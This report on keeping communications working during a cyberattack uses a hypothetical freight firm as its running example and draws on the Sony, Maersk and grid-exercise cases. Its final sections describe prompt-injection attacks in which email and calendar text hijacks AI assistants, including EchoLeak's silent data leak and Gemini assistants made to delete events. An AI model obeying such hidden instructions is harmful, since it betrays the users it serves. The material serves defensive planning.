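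Messages also change as people pass them on, as Sony's staff found. If one retelling in twenty alters something important, about one person in seven at the bottom of the tree gets a wrong version. Reading the message from a card helps, and so does sending it by text. A text arrives with its wording intact but doesn't prove that anyone has read it, so a company can text everyone first, then ring those who don't reply.

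### What Sony and Maersk improvised

The malware at Sony took about an hour to wipe nearly half of the company's personal computers and more than half of its servers, according to Fortune (2015). Lynton recalled in KAXE's *Sony CEO Reflects On Immobilizing Cyberattack 1 Year Later* (2015) that the first job was to set up a way to communicate, which the company did with text-message trees. Executives also had a phone tree, and employees used their own mobiles and Gmail accounts. Staff took old BlackBerrys out of storage. These could still send email because they ran on a different server. Sony issued 190 of them to key employees, according to Elkind's *Sony Pictures* (2015). A week after the attack, Sony had an emergency email system for its regular full-time staff.

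Lynton said Sony never missed a day's payroll or a day's production. Yet one contractor told Hess that a month after the attack his regular cheque didn't arrive, and that when he rang to ask why, the company asked him how much it paid him. A production assistant on *The Blacklist* had to wait each night for filming to finish in New York, drive to a contractor in Hollywood to collect the footage, and take it back to Sony. Production continued partly because people like him worked extra hours on days that were already 12 to 15 hours long.

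Maersk's office phones ran over the computer network and were useless, so Skou and others used WhatsApp on their private phones. Staff set up groups within minutes, according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, and Maersk later based parts of its contingency planning on such tools. At first Banks wanted to send a clean software build to the offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Maersk then sent the build over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where people copied it onto sticks.

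Maersk had also lost its Active Directory servers, and with them its record of staff accounts. One copy survived in Lagos, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the malware reached it. The local administrator removed the hard drive and flew with it on the corporate jet. Banks thinks this saved as much as four weeks.

In 2017 Maersk put its loss at $300 million. Banks's 2025 figure for the attack and recovery was $700 million, not counting lost revenue. Sony counted $41 million in out-of-pocket costs by the end of March 2015. Better backup communications would not have saved either company most of that money, so these figures are weak evidence of how much trouble improvising caused. The garbled instructions and the assistant's nightly drives show that more directly.

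Both companies were also lucky that the mobile networks still worked. Maersk had the further luck that NotPetya spread automatically, with nobody trying to follow the company's conversations. Improvising on private phones would be more dangerous against LAPSUS$. Microsoft found that the group broke into employees' personal accounts and took over their phone numbers to get into their employers' systems, so an executive who switched to Gmail might be moving to an account the attackers had already broken into.

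### Meeting without a calendar

A team can solve a complicated problem faster in one room than over a series of calls, but its usual office may be unavailable. By 11 a.m., everyone had left Maersk's Copenhagen office, where the barriers and gates no longer worked. To find out what had hit the company, Banks sent a few analysts to a nearby café.

A café is a reasonable meeting place at ten minutes' notice, but strangers can overhear. An organisation can choose in advance an assembly point with power, a good mobile signal, and a door that opens with a key instead of a badge. Some cash is worth keeping there, since the shops at Sony's studio could take nothing else. Pellworth could use its nearest warehouse, with a second one in reserve.

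Fixed meeting times remove the need for invitations. If Pellworth's team meets every four hours from 08:00, in person or on the fallback phones, anyone who loses contact knows when to try again and waits at most four hours. An international company should specify a time zone, because 08:00 in Copenhagen is 23:00 in Los Angeles.

Liaison officers serve the same purpose for partner organisations as assembly points do for staff. A liaison officer sits in the partner's control room, passes on decisions and questions, and can confirm whether the person on the phone really works there. Grid operators and industry executives could use liaison officers to carry out NERC's recommendation, reproduced by ThreatBeat, to coordinate better in a large emergency. But each post needs at least two officers on 12-hour shifts. They should know the business and be able to make decisions, so their own organisation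 will also want them. Most companies can spare officers for only one or two partners, and should swap names and photographs with the rest.

The meeting also needs a paper log. One person, with no other job in the room, writes down each decision, who made it and when, which channel carried it, and how the recipient checked the sender's identity. When the shift changes, the new team can read the log instead of calling the previous one. If someone later discovers an impostor, the team can use the log to find every instruction that person gave.

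Remote staff are the hardest to include, and GridEx reported this difficulty in 2023. They can't see a sign on the wall or walk to a colleague's desk, and they depend on the remote access that defenders are likely to cut. The Co-op shut off all of its remote access and told people who needed their work tools to go to one of its sites, which is reasonable for those who live nearby. If someone is 300 miles from the nearest office, the plan should name a local site, perhaps a partner's, or give them work they can do with only a telephone.

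Contractors are easy to forget as well. Sony's emergency email left them out, and the company had trouble reaching former employees whose personal data the hackers had stolen.

### Strangers on the call

An attacker can attend a fallback meeting if someone lets them in. Scattered Spider often joins its victims' response calls. According to Microsoft, LAPSUS$ deleted a company's systems, which set off the crisis response, and then joined the crisis calls to find out what the victim knew.

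Microsoft advised companies to verify people on such calls by sight or sound. This was good advice in 2022, and it still catches an intruder who makes little effort. But software can now imitate someone's voice from a short recording, and most executives have given interviews or spoken at conferences. Video can be faked too. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

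Questions about personal facts are a weaker identity check than voices, because they fail against anyone willing to look up the answers. LAPSUS$ callers gave help desks the right answers to questions such as a mother's maiden name or the first street someone had lived on. The FBI reports that Scattered Spider calls help desks several times, first to learn what a password reset requires, then to collect details about a particular employee, and finally to ask for the reset.

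In a call-back, the person who gets a suspicious call hangs up and rings a number recorded beforehand, preferably in the printed directory. A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker, because the real employee answers. Call-back fails if the attacker has taken over that number, as both groups have done by having numbers moved to another SIM card. For important orders, Pellworth should call the person back on a satellite phone or a landline, or ring a colleague who can see them.

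Code words let people check identity during a call, but a single word for the whole company stops being secure once an intruder hears it. A printed card of numbered words is better. The recipient picks a number, the caller reads out the matching word, and both cross it off. An attacker with a perfect voice clone and a stolen phone number still doesn't have the card. However, they could call headquarters and a warehouse at the same time, pretend to each to be the other, and relay the question and answer between them. Call-back prevents this, as long as the right person still controls the number.

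With repeat-back, the receiver repeats an instruction and the sender confirms it before anyone acts. This would have settled which plug Sony's staff should pull. But repeat-back doesn't verify the sender's identity, so an impostor can confirm a false order.

Before any of this, someone enrols each employee in person by checking their face and identity document, then adding their phone to the group or handing them a code card. Transport for London (TfL) checked the identity of all its staff in person after an attack in September 2024. Staff had to attend time slots to prove who they were and reset their passwords, 30,000 in all, according to Cyber Daily's *TfL issues in-person password resets for its 30k staff* (2024). At ten minutes each, this would take twelve and a half days with 50 desks open eight hours a day. Pellworth could enrol the holders of its 20 separate phones in an afternoon,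 if it does so before the attack.

| Check | What it defeats | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar voice or face | A careless stranger | A cloned voice or faked video |
| Personal questions | Someone who hasn't prepared | Anyone who has researched the employee |
| Call-back | A cloned voice, a faked caller ID | Someone who has taken over the number |
| One-time code word | A cloned voice, a stolen phone number | A stolen card, or someone relaying the answers |
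| Repeat-back | Mishearing and garbled relays | An impostor who confirms the false order |
| Enrolment in person | An invented employee, or the wrong phone | Someone who steals the phone afterwards |

None of these checks stops a real employee who is working for the attackers. LAPSUS$ advertised for employees willing to sell access to their employers' networks. Such a person would answer the call-back, know the code word and look right on camera. The best protection is to require two people for the most damaging orders and to keep the group small.

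### The journalist in the Signal group

In March 2025 Michael Waltz, the US national security adviser, set up a Signal group to coordinate air strikes on Yemen. The group included the vice president, the secretary of defence and Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom Waltz had added by mistake. Goldberg read the timing of the strikes before they happened. Nobody asked who he was, even when he left. A White House review reportedly found that Waltz's phone had saved Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman.

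Signal's encryption worked as intended, delivering each message only to the members of the group, but Waltz had added the wrong person. Signal lets two people compare a "safety number" to confirm that no one is intercepting their messages. That check would not have caught the mistake, because Waltz's phone really was connected to Goldberg's and the numbers would have matched. If Waltz had added the spokesman in person and checked the spokesman's phone, he would have noticed that the group did not appear there.

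A roll call would probably have caught the mistake too. Checking each person's name against a list would have taken a few minutes with about 18 people in the group. Pellworth should do this when its fallback group opens and whenever the membership changes. It should remove anyone who doesn't answer, and readmit them only after checking their identity by telephone.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is a good reason to ask a messaging supplier when it will finish moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected. But the weaknesses don't show that anyone can read a given app's messages today, and stronger encryption would not have kept Goldberg out.

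### When to check first

Every identity check takes time. If call-backs lengthened each call in the phone tree from three minutes to five, the tree would take 75 minutes instead of 45. Call-backs would also tend to fail, because the original caller would already be on the phone to the next person. A one-time code word suits a phone tree better because it takes a few seconds and doesn't need a second call.

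Too much suspicion also does harm. The FBI says Scattered Spider's methods make it harder for defenders to warn the companies the group is targeting. The FBI doesn't explain why, but staff trained to distrust unexpected calls about security may well hang up on a real warning.

A rough rule is to check an order before obeying it if the chance that it is false, multiplied by the damage from obeying a false order, is greater than the expected cost of the delay. Suppose one order in a hundred is false, and a five-minute delay costs Pellworth $5,000 on average because ransomware may spread in the meantime. Wrongly disconnecting a warehouse costs $20,000 in idle lorries, so obeying without a check has an expected cost of only $200. The manager should disconnect first and check afterwards. Wrongly giving a stranger an administrator's password might cost $10 million. At the same odds, the expected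 cost is $100,000, so that request can wait for a call-back.

The numbers are invented. Nobody will do this arithmetic during an emergency, so Pellworth should do it beforehand and print the result next to each order on its cards. Orders that stop something briefly will mostly need a code word, while orders that grant access, move money or turn systems back on will need a call-back and often a second person. But a false order to stop a hospital's systems, even briefly, could kill someone, and an order to halt AI systems at many companies would need its own rules.

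### Private messages and the duty to keep records

The features that make a private messenger attractive in an attack can also lead its users to break record-keeping laws. Waltz had set some of the messages in his group to disappear after one week and others after four. US law requires federal officials who do government business on a private account to copy the messages to an official one within 20 days. A judge later ordered the officials in the group to preserve the messages they still had. Companies have similar duties, and since 2021 US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because their staff discussed business on messaging apps that the firms didn't archive.

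Security teams have a reasonable case for keeping fewer records. An intruder who gets hold of a recording of an incident call learns what the defenders know and what they plan to do next, which is presumably why the Co-op told staff not to record or transcribe calls. But the company may later need to show a regulator, an insurer or a court who decided what, and its engineers will want to know why someone disconnected a particular server.

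Pellworth can largely meet both needs by keeping the records off the network. It can turn off disappearing messages on the separate phones, or set them to last longer than any likely incident, and have one person export the conversation to an encrypted drive each day. The paper log covers the voice calls. Pellworth's lawyers should decide in advance how long to keep these records and who may read them, because an engineer who isn't sure whether she may use the messaging app will probably go back to email.

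## Testing the fallback before it is needed

Pellworth Freight now has its separate phones, satellite phones and printed cards, but nobody has tried to run the company with them. Some faults, such as a flat battery, take a minute to find. Others may stay hidden until the company switches something off. For example, staff might be able to look up the satellite phone numbers only by signing in to the company network.

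### From a scheduled call to a day without email

The easiest test is a scheduled call on each device. At 10:00 on the first Tuesday of every month, someone at each warehouse takes the satellite phone into the yard and calls headquarters. Headquarters then calls back using the number in the directory to check that it is right.

CESER, the US Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergency response, organised a national version for energy companies in September 2026. Participants chose their own time and contacted at least two other organisations. They needed no scenario, and the average drill was supposed to last about 15 minutes, according to CESER's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026). In a sample worksheet from the participant guide, CESER's *2026 Resilient Communications Drill* (2026), an imaginary gas company discovers that it has the wrong contact details for a desk at the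 state's emergency centre. The worksheet also lists Skype as a method that worked, a mistake that a real call would have exposed, because Microsoft had closed the consumer version in May 2025.

A scheduled call can't show whether anyone would find the phone in the dark. The caller knows the date and may have charged the battery the night before. If the warehouses call one after another, headquarters also won't learn what happens when all twelve call at once.

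An unannounced call-out at night gives staff no chance to prepare. Only two organisers know the date. At 3 a.m., they tell the duty engineer to assume that an intruder is reading the email and to assemble the response team. Pellworth finds out who sleeps through a ringing phone, whether the only key to the equipment cabinet is at home with someone on leave, and whether the engineer is willing to wake her manager. CESER offers a no-notice version of its drill, which also tests whether staff can find the contact lists and troubleshooting guides.

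Night tests disrupt people's sleep, so Pellworth should leave out anyone who has to drive a lorry at six. CESER tells participants to begin every message by saying that it is an exercise. Pellworth should do the same but still use its code words, because an attacker could ring at night and claim to be running a drill. The call-out does little to test whether the channels would survive an attack, since the mobile networks are working normally that night. It also covers only one night, and a team that assembles quickly on a Tuesday in March might not do so on 26 December.

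In an exercise with an inject, a facilitator interrupts the scenario and hands each player a card stating that email, chat and phones have stopped working. Pellworth can then see whether anyone declares the loss, whether the warehouses all move to the same channel, and whether people remember the sealed envelopes. The players should have to fetch the satellite phones and use them, not just say they would.

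The real systems keep running during a simulation, so a player might look up a satellite phone number in the company address book without anyone noticing that the attack would have taken down the address book too. An observer with a copy of the dependency trace can record each such lapse. This requires one extra person per team and catches much of what the simulation would otherwise miss.

The hardest test is a day of real work on fallback channels alone. Pellworth could disable the email, chat and desk phones at one warehouse and have its staff load real lorries from paper. Administrators should turn the accounts off, because people who have only promised not to use email will check it. Staff might discover that customers send address changes by email, or that a supplier's website delivers its login codes to a desk phone. The U.S. Army's *Beyond SATCOM* recommends a similar test for military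 units, with "radio-only" periods in training and an explicit assessment of the PACE plan afterwards.

Even this test is milder than an attack, because Pellworth would choose a quiet day and warn its customers, eleven other warehouses would work normally, and an administrator could restore everything in minutes. Pellworth should start with a half-day test and agree in advance what would end it, such as a late delivery of medicine. A hospital could start with its finance office, where a lost message is unlikely to hurt anyone.

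### What to measure

Participants should decide what counts as success before the test starts, as Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026). Otherwise one team may count an alert as a success while another expects someone to have investigated and contained the threat. Four measures cover most of what a communications test can show.

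The first measure is the share of people reached within a fixed time. The organiser should count replies, since a phone can receive a text while its owner is asleep, and divide by the number of people on the list. That number should include people on holiday, because an attack could happen while they are away and leaving them out would overstate how many people can be reached.

The time until enough decision-makers are connected often matters more. If any three of five managers can approve a shutdown, and they join after 6, 9, 31 and 40 minutes with one never answering, approval is impossible until minute 31. The average joining time doesn't measure this delay, because two managers can't approve anything however early they join. In an example from Hsu, a security team spots an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. She also notes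 that the FBI wants to cut the time it takes to warn victims from days to hours and from hours to minutes. Faster warnings help less if the company then spends half an hour looking for a manager who can approve a response.

To measure the accuracy of a relayed order, the organiser can divide it into facts and compare each recipient's written copy with the original. Suppose an order contains five facts and goes to twelve warehouses, which get 57 of the 60 facts right. That is 95 percent, but if the three errors are at three different warehouses, only nine of the twelve, or 75 percent, have a correct order. Pellworth should report the 75 percent, because a warehouse that has the right deadline can still disconnect the wrong system.

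Grid operators already have to do a similar check. In 2015 FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a standard that requires three-part communications, the industry's name for repeat-back, and a yearly assessment of how well operators follow the protocols. The 2026 compliance monitoring plan adds communication protocols and operating instructions as an area of risk, according to Texas RE's *From the Desk of the CEO*.

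The last measure is how many hours the team can keep a channel going before something runs out. Pellworth's hourly satellite calls show why this needs a long test. Calling twelve warehouses in five-minute slots keeps the headquarters handset in constant use, so a battery with four hours of talk time is flat by mid-morning, and the caller would probably tire sooner. Each warehouse uses its handset for only five minutes an hour and would see no problem.

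### The monthly test that NERC requires

Regular testing is compulsory for some organisations. NERC's current communications standard, *COM-001-3 Communications* (2020), applies to the companies that run the North American grid. Reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities (which match supply to demand in their areas) must each designate an alternative way for their operators to talk to specified counterparts. They must test it at least once every calendar month. If a test fails, they have two hours to begin repairs or name a replacement.

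The company must start the repair by the deadline, but the standard doesn't limit how long the repair may take. NERC treats a missed monthly test as a severe violation. If a company runs the test but responds late to a failure, the violation becomes more serious with the delay and is rated severe after eight hours. Under a separate rule, if the ordinary channel fails for 30 minutes or longer, the company must notify its counterparts within 60 minutes of detecting the failure, presumably over the alternative channel.

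According to FERC (2015), NERC explained that the alternative channel must use a different medium from the primary one. This excludes a second handset on the same line, but two different media can still share a power supply or a building. The monthly rule also doesn't set a time of day or require tests to be unannounced. An operator could satisfy it with a call at 10:00 on 1 July and another on 31 August, 61 days apart.

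NERC's requirements are uneven. Distribution companies and power plant operators must be able to communicate but do not have to keep or test an alternative. NERC also requires a means of communication between control centres and field staff, but not a tested backup for it. This omission is significant because the Ukrainian utilities attacked in 2015 had to send people to substations to restore power.

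The standard may not cover the hotline that lacked a diverse path in 2023 either. It requires a reliability coordinator to have an alternative channel to each neighbouring coordinator on the same interconnected grid. A coordinator could have a tested second line to every neighbour while the hotline that joins all the coordinators still had only one path.

### What twelve successful tests prove

Companies must keep written evidence of their tests for twelve months. Suppose an auditor looks through that file and finds twelve successes. If a channel fails a test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with those results at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability equal to 5 percent:

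p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A channel that failed more than about 22 percent of the time would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all twelve tests, so the auditor can reasonably rule out a failure rate that high. But a channel that failed 20 percent of the time would have had a 7 percent chance of passing them all.

| Successful tests in a row | Time needed at one a month | Highest plausible failure rate |
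|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 22% |
| 24 | 2 years | 12% |
| 59 | About 5 years | 5% |
| 299 | About 25 years | 1% |

If one of the twelve tests fails, the upper limit rises to about 34 percent. Pellworth could pool the tests from its 13 satellite phones, which total 156 a year. With no failures, the formula would give a limit of about 2 percent, but only by treating the phones as independent, and they all use one satellite operator and one account. Thirteen successful calls on the same morning are much weaker evidence about the operator than thirteen spread over a year.

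The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the emergency. A company that always tests at 10:00 with a charged phone learns the failure rate only under those conditions. It has run no tests during an attack, so the upper limit on the failure rate during one is still 100 percent. Even 25 years of monthly calls wouldn't reveal that an intruder could suspend the account in an afternoon. Pellworth could learn more by hiring a tester who, with the satellite operator's permission, tries to talk the operator into suspending the account. The tester could also try to join the fallback messaging group uninvited.

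Monthly tests are still worthwhile, mainly because they shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed. If an account lapses on a random day, a monthly test finds the problem after about two weeks on average, while a yearly test finds it after six months.

### Exercises that run on the tools they take away

In November 2021, industry executives worked through a scenario with a widespread loss of landline and mobile service, Utility Dive reported. They met by video, so they never had to find one another without the video call. The whole exercise was virtual because of the pandemic, according to The Hill's *Hundreds participate in electric grid cyberattack simulation amid increasing threats*, and players in the accompanying distributed play also used online tools.

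The grid operator PJM held its part of the exercise from 09:00 to 17:00 on two weekdays. According to the *GridEx VI After Action Report* (Figuli, 2021), the organisers wanted to keep it a security drill, with little or no blackout or restoration. This kept the exercise manageable, but it left out the work for which operators would most need their voice channels.

The pandemic explains the online format in 2021, but attendance is one reason to keep people online in any year. In 2023, more than 200 executives and officials joined a hybrid version, some in NERC's Washington office and the rest remotely (Sythe, 2024, *GridEx VII Report*). Many would probably have declined a full day's travel, and executives who don't attend can't learn from the exercise or agree to pay for anything afterwards.

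Cost also limits testing. In 2021, PJM had 71 planners and trainers for 63 players, even though the exercise left the real systems running. Liberty Eclipse, a hands-on exercise on real equipment in a controlled environment, had over 250 participants from more than 20 organisations, according to the Department of Energy. GridEx had about 15,000 players in 2023. An organiser with a fixed budget must choose between testing a few organisations thoroughly and giving many a milder test.

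The strongest reason is safety. Grid operators can't disconnect a control room's phones while it is running a live grid, and facilitators need a reliable way to stop the exercise if a real emergency begins.

In *Train as you fight* (30 November 2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that government security teams should train as armed forces do, regularly and under realistic pressure, because a checklist doesn't show how people will behave when an attacker does something unexpected. Their best evidence is that their own exercises showed that documented procedures had left out some of the people inside and outside the organisation who needed to take part. They also ask whether recall rosters, the lists used to summon staff, exist and are up to date.

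West and Gologorsky are right that leaders need to watch people perform, but much of this testing doesn't require an elaborate exercise. Pellworth could check its recall roster with one night of phone calls. West and Gologorsky also say teams can train effectively without an exact replica of their network. They recommend repeating comparable tests, and give the hypothetical example of an analyst who goes from 50 percent accuracy in four hours to 75 percent in three. A real analyst might improve partly by getting used to the format. But repeating a test would also show whether GridEx players are improving, which is hard to see when the scenarios change.

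Organisers can also remove some of the online tools for part of the day. Halfway through a video tabletop, the facilitator could end the call and ask everyone to reassemble by telephone, using only numbers they have on paper. Anyone who hasn't managed it after 20 minutes can rejoin by video. With 200 participants this would take about 67 hours of executives' time in total, which is a lot, but they would probably learn more about their directory than they would from another 20 minutes of discussion. Planners can put injects in sealed envelopes so that players don't need email to receive them. The facilitators should keep a separate channel, along with an agreed phrase that means the emergency is real.

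Compliance rules give companies little reason to go further. Graham explains in *GridEx VIII* that one standard requires utilities to test their cyber incident response plans at least once every 15 months, and that they can meet this requirement with a ready-made tabletop exercise from the electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The exercise is a slide deck with notes for the facilitator. This is a sensible starting point for a utility with a tiny security team, but a large utility can meet the same requirement without anyone using a radio.

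### What became of the hotline and the directory

The 2023 exercise produced two specific recommendations about communications, which Sythe presented in April 2024. NERC was "to implement enhancements" to the reliability coordinators' hotline. The information-sharing centre was only "to consider" developing a satellite phone directory for the industry council, so it could carry out the recommendation without producing a directory.

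Daily Energy Insider reported that the executives met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and that several companies had begun to carry some of them out. Manny Cancel, the head of the information-sharing centre, told reporters that lessons were no use "if we don't put them into practice", and the centre was preparing an action plan.

There is little later evidence about the hotline or the directory. APPA's notice about the report on the 2025 exercise mentions neither, but it is short and could have omitted finished work. NERC may have given the hotline a second path without announcing it, and would have good reason not to publish the route. The 2025 recommendation on communication processes, which ThreatBeat reproduced, suggests that the people who would use the hotline and the directory still had trouble working together, but not that either was still missing.

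A more ambitious response was still being planned. Sythe had advised the industry in slides to build on earlier work on resilient communications, and EPRI (2025) presented its proposed national system jointly with the information-sharing centre. EPRI said that no nationwide, coordinated solution existed at that point, and that the project's only objectives were a technical specification and a business plan.

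The September 2026 drill is the clearest sign of follow-through. CESER ran it with the information-sharing centre and based it on lessons from GridEx and its own Clear Path exercises, including a recommendation to hold drills on backup and emergency channels. But CESER had already held a similar drill in July 2023, before GridEx revealed the missing directory. Participants successfully used several contingency channels, including satellite phones, according to CESER's *2023's Exercise Program Helps Fortify America's Energy Sector*.

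CESER keeps each organisation's feedback confidential and uses it only to identify overall participation trends. Outsiders may therefore learn how many companies took part in 2026 but not how many failed to reach anyone, so they can't tell from the drill whether the industry is improving.

Hsu argues that closing a ticket proves only that someone completed an action, and that the organisation should repeat the test to find out whether the fix worked. Planners could test the hotline by blocking its usual path and timing how long all 17 reliability coordinators take to reconnect. They could test the directory by handing an executive a satellite phone and asking them to call a named counterpart. Both tests would fit into GridEx IX in 2027, and NERC could publish the times without revealing anyone's number or the route the calls took.

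## Where AI sits in email, meetings and scheduling

Suppose Pellworth's duty engineer emails the twelve warehouse managers to call an urgent meeting. One AI model may help her write the message. Others may check it for spam, rank it in each inbox, and shorten it to two lines that a busy manager reads instead of the full message. If she asks for a time that suits everyone, a model may search the calendars and book the meeting. This makes her email an AI-mediated tool, meaning a tool in which an AI model reads, writes, filters, summarises, routes or arranges messages and meetings.

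Pellworth wrote its fallback plan in case attackers took over its email. In an AI halt, the email might still work without the models. Losing the models could be a nuisance or could stop the meeting from happening, depending on what they were doing. Models can also cause trouble while running, if their output is wrong or an outsider has influenced it. They may also share servers and logins with the email.

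### What the models do now

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can archive, delete and move messages in Outlook, mark them as junk, and write inbox rules. It can also find a time when several people are free, book the meeting and a room, and add an agenda, according to a March announcement (Microsoft, 2026). Over the summer, the company built drafting help into the window where people write email.

Mitchell (2026) reported in April, in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox*, that Copilot, which used to act only on request, could now sort email and reschedule clashing meetings without being asked. Microsoft first offered this through an early-access programme. It also planned to add a view to Outlook in October that lists long-running jobs, such as the work of AI agents.

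Google has used its Gemini models to add similar features to Gmail. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes summaries of long threads and answers to questions about the inbox, and mentions that Gmail already used AI to block spam. In February, Barnes (2026) announced in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* that many of the new features would reach businesses, starting with early testers.

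Microsoft Teams has a meeting assistant called Facilitator and offers recaps that summarise what was on the screen, according to A Guide to Cloud, a blog about Microsoft's products. Zoom's assistant transcribes and summarises calls, and Slack's assistant summarises channels and threads.

Figures for how many people could use these features are easier to find than figures for how many do. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Lichtenberg (2026), but that includes people who have never opened a summary. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, before most of the features above existed. Each business counts once in that total, whether three of its staff use Copilot or 30,000 do. A more useful number for Pellworth is how many of its staff have an assistant with permission to change their mail or calendar, which its own administrator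 can look up.

### What happens if the model stops

| Function | What still works without the model | What staff then have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | Sending and receiving | Write their own |
| Summarising threads | Every message is still there | Read them |
| Ranking mail | Mail arrives in order of time | Look for the urgent messages |
| Filtering spam | Mail arrives with the junk, unless the supplier holds everything back | Sort it and watch for fraud |
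| Transcribing calls | The call | Take notes |
| Proposing and booking meetings | The calendar and the meetings in it | Ask people when they are free |
| An agent that manages the calendar | Existing entries, some of them half changed | Find out what the agent was doing |
| An agent that routes security alerts | The detectors, but perhaps nobody receives the alerts | Watch the unsorted queue |

In most of these rows, staff lose a feature but keep the tool. A user commented under Microsoft's March announcement that scheduling through Copilot had worked the week before, but that it was now handing meetings over to ordinary Outlook. This is one comment about an unexplained fault, but it describes a good way for a tool to fail, because the user could still book the meeting.

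Gmail could probably do something similar for sorting mail. According to HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026), Gmail used keywords to categorize messages before it used Gemini, and users can switch off the new AI features. But an older method only helps in an emergency if the supplier has kept it ready to run.

If the spam filter stops, the supplier can either deliver every message, including fraudulent ones, or hold all mail until the filter returns. Customers rarely see this choice. Holding mail is safer on an ordinary day, but during an emergency it would turn the loss of the filter into an email outage. Pellworth should ask its supplier which it would do.

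Agents are harder to stop cleanly because they carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose an agent is moving Pellworth's emergency meeting from 09:00 to 10:00 and has changed seven managers' calendars when someone switches it off. The other five managers will turn up an hour early, and neither group will have any reason to think its calendar is wrong. A list of unfinished jobs, like the one Microsoft has planned for Outlook, would be worth copying onto paper before anyone switches the agent off.

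Some of an agent's work also continues after the agent has stopped. The mail system runs inbox rules, so a rule that Copilot wrote will probably keep running without Copilot. A rule that archives all messages from an unfamiliar address could hide a warning from a supplier's emergency account days after the halt. Administrators should review the rules as well as the agents. The forwarding rule that LAPSUS$ created is another reason to do so.

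An organisation can also keep the tool but be unable to use it because there is too much work. Many security teams use AI to group alerts, close the ones that look harmless and pass the rest to an analyst. Suppose a team gets 2,400 alerts a day and the model passes on 96 of them. At ten minutes each, those take 16 hours, or two analysts' shifts. Without the model, all 2,400 would still arrive and would take 400 hours, or 50 shifts, so a team of two would read one in 25 of them.

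AI systems can handle far more work than any human team could. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) credits more than 100 AI models at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with stopping 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts, about 50,000 a day, between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If the models stopped, Binance could let the attempts through or suspend the services they target, but it could not have people check them.

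Telephone companies use AI to predict traffic, find faults, and switch off radio equipment at quiet times to save power. Routing a call doesn't generally depend on any of this, so the phones should keep working if the models stop. But if the models stop at 4 a.m. while some of the equipment is off, and nothing else turns it back on, the network could be short of capacity when people wake up and start calling each other about the emergency. Pellworth could ask its carriers what settings their networks return to without the models.

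### Hidden instructions in emails and invitations

A running model can do more harm than a stopped one, because people may act on what it produces. It can make harmful errors even without an attacker. Suppose the engineer writes, "Disconnect the warehouse at noon unless a medicine delivery is still loading," and the model's summary leaves out the condition about the delivery. The manager receives a clear but wrong order that appears to come from a colleague. Repeat-back would catch the error if the manager repeated the order to the engineer, but not if the manager's AI assistant drafted the reply from the original email, which still contains the condition.

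Attackers can also cause such errors deliberately through prompt injection, by putting instructions for the model in text that it will read. When a user asks an assistant about recent emails, the software sends the model those emails together with the user's request. The model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from sentences in a stranger's email. An attacker who can send someone an email or a meeting invitation may therefore be able to influence that person's assistant without stealing a password.

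In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions for Google's Gemini assistants in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, using only their own accounts. They then asked the assistants ordinary questions about mail or meetings. Across 14 scenarios, the actions they triggered included deleting calendar events, revealing emails, starting a video stream through Zoom and opening the windows of a flat.

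The researchers rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high to critical. On their scale, deleting a meeting has only a minor effect on daily work, because the user can easily reschedule it. That is fair on an ordinary day, but a team using its calendar to arrange a response to an attack could lose hours if a meeting disappeared, and might blame the outage for the disappearance.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added a step that asks users to confirm sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that suitable defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. The confirmation step depends on users reading what they approve, which they are less likely to do during an emergency.

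Reddy and Gujral describe how EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal information by sending one email. The email read like a normal business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not catch it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own files. It followed the instructions hidden in the email and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The recipient's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service that the security rules trusted.

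Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link, though here the victim did have to use Copilot. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the user would have seen only a broken image.

The security research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public, and knew of no attacker who had used it. An attacker who did could have accessed a response team's email without holding an account at the company, so a roll call would not have helped.

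Hidden text can also make an AI assistant show the user a false message. Permiso, a security company, got Copilot to add a fake security alert with a link to an otherwise normal summary. The alert appeared in Copilot's usual layout, so it looked like an official notice from Microsoft. A forged order to move to a new emergency channel could look just as convincing. Managers would be protected if they remembered Pellworth's rule that switch notices never contain a link, or if they read the original email.

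### Where the flaws stand in 2026

Researchers have kept finding new flaws as companies fix individual ones. In January, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described another attack using the text of a calendar invitation, this time to obtain private meeting details. Google had already mitigated the flaw.

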